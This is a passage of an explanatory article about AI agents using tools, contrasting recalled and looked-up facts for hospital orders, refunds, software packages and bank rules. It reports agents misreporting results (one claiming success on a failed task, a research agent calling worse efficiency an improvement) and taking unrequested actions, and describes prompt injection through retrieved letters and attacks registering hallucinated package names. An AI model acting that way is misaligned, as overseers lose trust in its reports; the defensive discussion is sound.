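A model can work from memory to suggest arguments, explain an unfamiliar doctrine or propose search terms, as long as the lawyer treats the results as leads to follow up. Anything that goes to a court or a client as a statement of law needs a retrieved authority, its current status in a citator and the passage that contains the court's own ruling. The lawyer who signs the document should read that passage in the original judgment. If a deadline leaves no time to read every case, the lawyer should cite fewer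 cases.

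## Choosing for agents that use tools

A wrong medical or legal answer usually does harm only after a person acts on it, but an AI agent can act on it directly. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, which are functions of other software, such as a search, a payment or a prescription order. If a model recalls the wrong ramipril limit while answering a question, a doctor still has to write the prescription, but an agent filling in an order can send the wrong figure to the pharmacy before anyone reads it.

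Errors also add up over a task. If a task depends on ten facts and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). One error can also cause the next. Once the agent has written 5 mg from memory into the patient's record, a later lookup returns that figure as if it were a retrieved fact.

### Four kinds of fact in one order

If a doctor asks a hospital's agent to raise a patient's ramipril to the maximum dose, the agent needs four kinds of fact. A shop's refund agent needs the same four kinds.

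| Kind of fact | Ramipril order | Refund | Can it come from recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to call the tool | Whether the dose field takes milligrams or tablets | Whether the amount field takes dollars or cents | Only if the interface is old and stable, and a wrong call fails visibly |
| The organization's rules | The formulary's dose limit, and whether a pharmacist must countersign | The amount above which a manager must agree | No |
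| The current state of the world | The patient's latest GFR and current drugs | Whether the customer paid, and whether the shop has already refunded them | No |
| General knowledge | Ramipril can build up when the kidneys fail | Refunds usually go back to the card that paid | Yes, to decide what to look up |

The hospital should treat the dose limit as one of its own rules and make the agent look it up, because here the number goes into an order. Public drug labels contain the limit, so it could otherwise count as general knowledge.

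A log of the order shows a reviewer very different things in the two cases:

| Item | Log after a lookup | Log after recall |
|---|---|---|
| GFR | 25, laboratory system, 8:10 today | 42, no source |
| Maximum dose | 2.5 mg, formulary entry in force since June 1, 2026 | 5 mg, no source |
| Unit of the dose field | Milligrams, current documentation of the ordering system | Milligrams, no source |
| Countersignature | Pharmacist, hospital protocol | No entry |

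The unit the agent recalled is correct, but the reviewer can't tell that from the log. The countersignature is a bigger problem, because if the agent has neither memorized nor retrieved a rule, the log won't show that the agent broke it. The ordering software therefore has to check for the countersignature itself.

An agent should get facts about the current state from the system that holds them, not from a document that describes them. In *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) gave models tools for querying a financial data provider directly instead of searching company reports. The models answered 69.7% of the questions about financial figures correctly. For other questions, the data the tools returned was much less relevant. Every call left a record that a reviewer could inspect.

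### Software packages that don't exist

Coding agents provide the best evidence on recalled interfaces. Most software uses packages, ready-made code that a programmer or agent installs by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent package names. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and does little harm. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can upload malicious code under it, which the same command will then install. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that when an automated agent installs such a package, the code may run in the agent's own environment and steal data from it.

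In a 2025 study of 16 models and 576,000 code samples, Spracklen and colleagues found that on average 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna and colleagues, 2025) also counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training cutoff, because the model could only have guessed its name.

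In April 2026, Churilov repeated the study by Spracklen and colleagues with five newer models and no retrieval (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). The rates of invented package names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did no worse than the commercial ones, unlike the open models in the earlier study. All five models had 104 invented names in common. Registries block some of these names, but an attacker who registered one of the others could reach users of several companies' models.

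Older figures may be somewhat too high. Churilov's first versions counted some correct code as errors, because a package's name can differ from the name programs use for it. Fixing this and other mistakes lowered the rates by about a fifth. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages can raise the measured rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

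Attackers don't seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names, of which 25 were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers keeping the names from attackers. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. An attacker needs only one name that models suggest often, and Churilov estimates that finding candidates on this scale would cost about $1,160.

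Models do much worse when the user supplies the false name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking how to use a package that doesn't exist, and 16 went along with the request. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an installation command, examples and a security tip. The model with the lowest error rate in the study described another nonexistent package as coming from Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to check. An agent could also pick up a false name from a typing error or an old document.

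Looking up a package's name in the registry catches packages that don't exist, but not those an attacker has registered. A company that lets agents install software should therefore keep a list of approved packages and have the installation tool reject everything else.

### When documentation helps

Supplying current documentation usually improves results but doesn't make them reliable. Djire and colleagues gave eight small open models retrieved package information for four programming languages. Retrieval lowered the rate of invented packages in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Larger models may benefit more consistently.

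*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on 270 changes to Python libraries. The models received either a short description of each change or the description plus the full documentation.

| Result | Short description | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code that at least partly followed the change | 75% | 93% |
| Share of that code that ran | 43% | 66% |
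| Both, approximately | 32% | 62% |

Even with the documentation, more than a third of the attempts failed. Functions with changed details, such as parameters, caused more trouble than entirely new ones. The researchers suggest that small changes conflict most with what a model has memorized. A revised ramipril limit is this kind of change, since only the number differs. Having the models reason first and then check their own code raised the share of attempts that ran by about a tenth.

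Documentation helps most with interfaces that a model hasn't seen. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. An agent passed only if it made every required change and no others. Adding the relevant documentation raised the pass rate by 7 percentage points on average.

Box, a file storage service, introduced a feature called hubs after most of the models' training cutoffs. Documentation raised scores by 19 points on tasks that used hubs, but by only 3.4 points on other Box tasks, a gain that could be due to chance. In one run without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to build a hub with an older feature, got empty replies and reported success. With documentation, it used the right functions and completed the task.

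More documentation is not always better. When the researchers supplied documentation for all four services at once, scores on Linear tasks fell by 4 points on average. They also found that agents that looked up the correct value after an error tended to score higher, while agents that repeated the same call tended to fail. Fan and colleagues' coding results showed that web search doesn't solve the problem either.

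An agent can use a familiar interface from memory when a wrong call would produce an error message and change nothing. A dose field is more dangerous if it accepts "5" whether the agent means milligrams or tablets. The agent should read the current documentation before using such a field, and the hospital can make mistakes less likely by requiring a unit with every dose.

### Following an organization's rules

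An organization's internal rules are usually missing from a model's training text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes this as the normal situation for agents at work. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ³-Banking, a test of how well agents find and apply such rules. It has 97 customer-service tasks at a fictional bank, whose products, procedures and tools are covered in 698 documents. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from about 19 documents. Another model plays the customer, and the agent passes only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

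In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's recent transactions, the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it instead. An agent that relied on general knowledge would probably freeze the card, because that is a sensible response to a lost wallet.

The researchers varied what the agents could read:

| What the agent could read | Tasks passed on the first try, March 2026 |
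|---|---|
| No documents | About 2%, average of all models |
| All 698 documents at once | About 12%, best model |
| Whatever it found by searching | 25.5%, best model |
| Only the necessary documents, supplied in advance | 39.7%, best model |

The 2% corresponds to two tasks that check whether an agent avoids inventing an answer, so recall alone solved almost none of the tasks. Perfect retrieval wouldn't have been enough either, because the best model failed 60% of the tasks even when given the right documents.

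Scores have since risen. Sierra, which developed the test, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5 in its update *τ-knowledge* (2026). The model passed 20.6% of the tasks on all four attempts, so a bank can't assume that an agent that completes a task once will do so again. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first (51.3%), then Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%). Some of the improvement may come from corrections to the tasks and the grading, which Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted in August.

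Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures from their original experiments by cause. The table gives the approximate shares for four causes, which don't add up to 100% because the researchers describe only the most common and informative ones.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor searches and unwarranted assumptions | 23% | A customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
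| Products that affect one another | 14.5% | The agent chooses a promotional bonus over an account with a higher interest rate |
| Steps in the wrong order | 5% | The agent requests a higher credit limit while a dispute is open, so the bank rejects it automatically |
| Trust in the customer's claims | 4% | The customer claims that the bank has approved all disputes, and the agent pays the credits without checking |

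In the last example, the agent accepted a fact about the current state from the conversation when it could have looked it up. A hospital's agent would make the same mistake if it took a patient's word for their GFR.

Stronger agents search again whenever the conversation brings up something new, while the weakest agents search once at the start. Stronger agents don't necessarily search more, though. GPT-5.5 chose better search terms than GPT-5.2 and made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4. Sierra also found that many agents complete the requested action and then take another that nobody asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card.

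Another test, AutomationBench-AA, penalizes forbidden actions directly. It has 657 tasks in simulated business software and replaced τ³-Banking in Artificial Analysis's general index in September. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at the time, met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but an organization still shouldn't rely on an agent to apply its most important rules. For example, the bank's payment software can block credits for open disputes, whatever the agent has read or concluded.

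### Auditing a research agent claim by claim

Some agents write reports instead of placing orders, and other people or agents then act on what they write. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures of how easily a reader can check such a report:

- coverage = claims that trace back to a source / all claims
- soundness = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
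- contradiction transparency = conflicts that the report mentions / all conflicts among the sources
- audit effort = average time an expert needs to check a claim

The paper's example is a report on whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate than recall. The agent finds four sources and makes three claims: that retrieval raises accuracy by 14–18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the gains apply to models of every size and in every field. An agent that goes straight from sources to claims can trace only one of the three, a coverage of 0.33. Only one of its four citations supports the claim it is attached to, a soundness of 0.25. It mentions none of the conflicts among its sources, so its contradiction transparency is 0. A second agent records which source supports or contradicts each step of its reasoning and scores 1.0 on all three measures.

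The researchers constructed this example to explain the measures, so it isn't evidence that real agents would improve as much. Soundness also measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the agent got the claim from that source, so a claim recalled from memory would pass if a source supported it.

An ordinary log of an agent's actions is not enough for this kind of audit. Rasheed and colleagues describe a research agent called The AI Scientist that was asked to reduce the resources needed to train a model. Its method needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, but the agent reported this as better efficiency because accuracy had improved. The log showed which programs had run but not how the agent got from the results to that claim, so reviewers spent hours working it out.

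The same measures can apply to an order if each parameter counts as a claim, but an average is not enough. With sources for three of its four parameters, the ramipril order has 75% coverage, but it is still unsafe if the dose has no source. Rasheed and colleagues recommend blocking unverified claims before anyone uses them, and a hospital can block an order with an unverified parameter in the same way.

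### Instructions in retrieved text

A retrieved document can contain instructions as well as facts. The model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in the document as if the user had written it. An attacker can exploit this, much as they could poison a corpus, but the model can also follow a stray instruction that nobody planted. For example, a letter from another clinic might contain the sentence "Increase ramipril to 10 mg", which was written for someone else and based on the patient's condition last year.

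An agent should treat retrieved text as data. It can report that a letter recommends 10 mg of a drug, but only the doctor's request and the hospital's rules should determine what it orders. Instructing the model to follow this rule helps, but it may not always comply, so the tools need limits too. An agent that only reads letters can be denied permission to place orders. If one agent has to do both, the ordering software can require the doctor to confirm any change the doctor didn't request.

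### Lookup, logging and approval

Three safeguards follow from the four kinds of fact. The agent looks up every rule and every current value before taking an irreversible action. The software logs the source of each parameter. If a source is missing, a person has to approve the action.

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 orders. In 50 of them, at least one parameter comes from memory, and 10 of those orders are wrong. The other 950 have a source for every parameter, but 19 are still wrong because a document was out of date or the agent misapplied it. Suppose also that a forced lookup finds a source for 40 of the 50, that 2% of those 40 are still wrong, and that a careful approver catches 80% of errors. These numbers are illustrative.

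| Safeguard | Approvals needed | Wrong orders that go through |
|---|---|---|
| None, or logging alone | 0 | 29 |
| Lookup only | 0 | About 22 |
| Approval where a source is missing | 50 | 21 |
| Lookup, then approval where a source is still missing | 10 | About 20 |
| Approval of every order | 1,000 | 6 if approvers stay careful, 23 if they catch only 20% |

Logging helps trace errors afterwards, though it doesn't prevent them by itself. The approval rule also depends on logging, because the software can't request approval unless it can identify which parameters lack a source.

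Looking values up first cuts approvals by four-fifths, leaving approvers more time for each one. Requiring approval for every order would be best if approvers stayed careful, but automation bias makes that unlikely after hundreds of correct orders. Nearly all the errors that remain after lookup and approval have a cited source, so an action that could kill a patient or empty an account needs approval even when its log is complete.

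The model shouldn't write the log, because it could attach a source to a value it recalled. The software can instead record each lookup and compare the result with the value in the order. Better still, it can copy the GFR from the laboratory system into the order, so the model never retypes it. The software should also repeat the lookup just before submitting the order, in case a new result has arrived.

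When the agent asks for approval, the screen should show which facts have no source. If it shows only "Approve this order?", a pharmacist can easily approve the order without checking anything. Adding "Maximum dose: 5 mg, no source found" lets the pharmacist see what to check. A delay before the pharmacy dispenses the drug also helps, because the hospital can cancel the order until then.

Before the agent handles real orders, the hospital can repeat the missing-entry test by asking the agent to place an order instead of answering a question. If the hospital removes the ramipril entry from a test copy of the formulary and the agent still orders 5 mg, the agent took the dose from memory and the software did not block the order.
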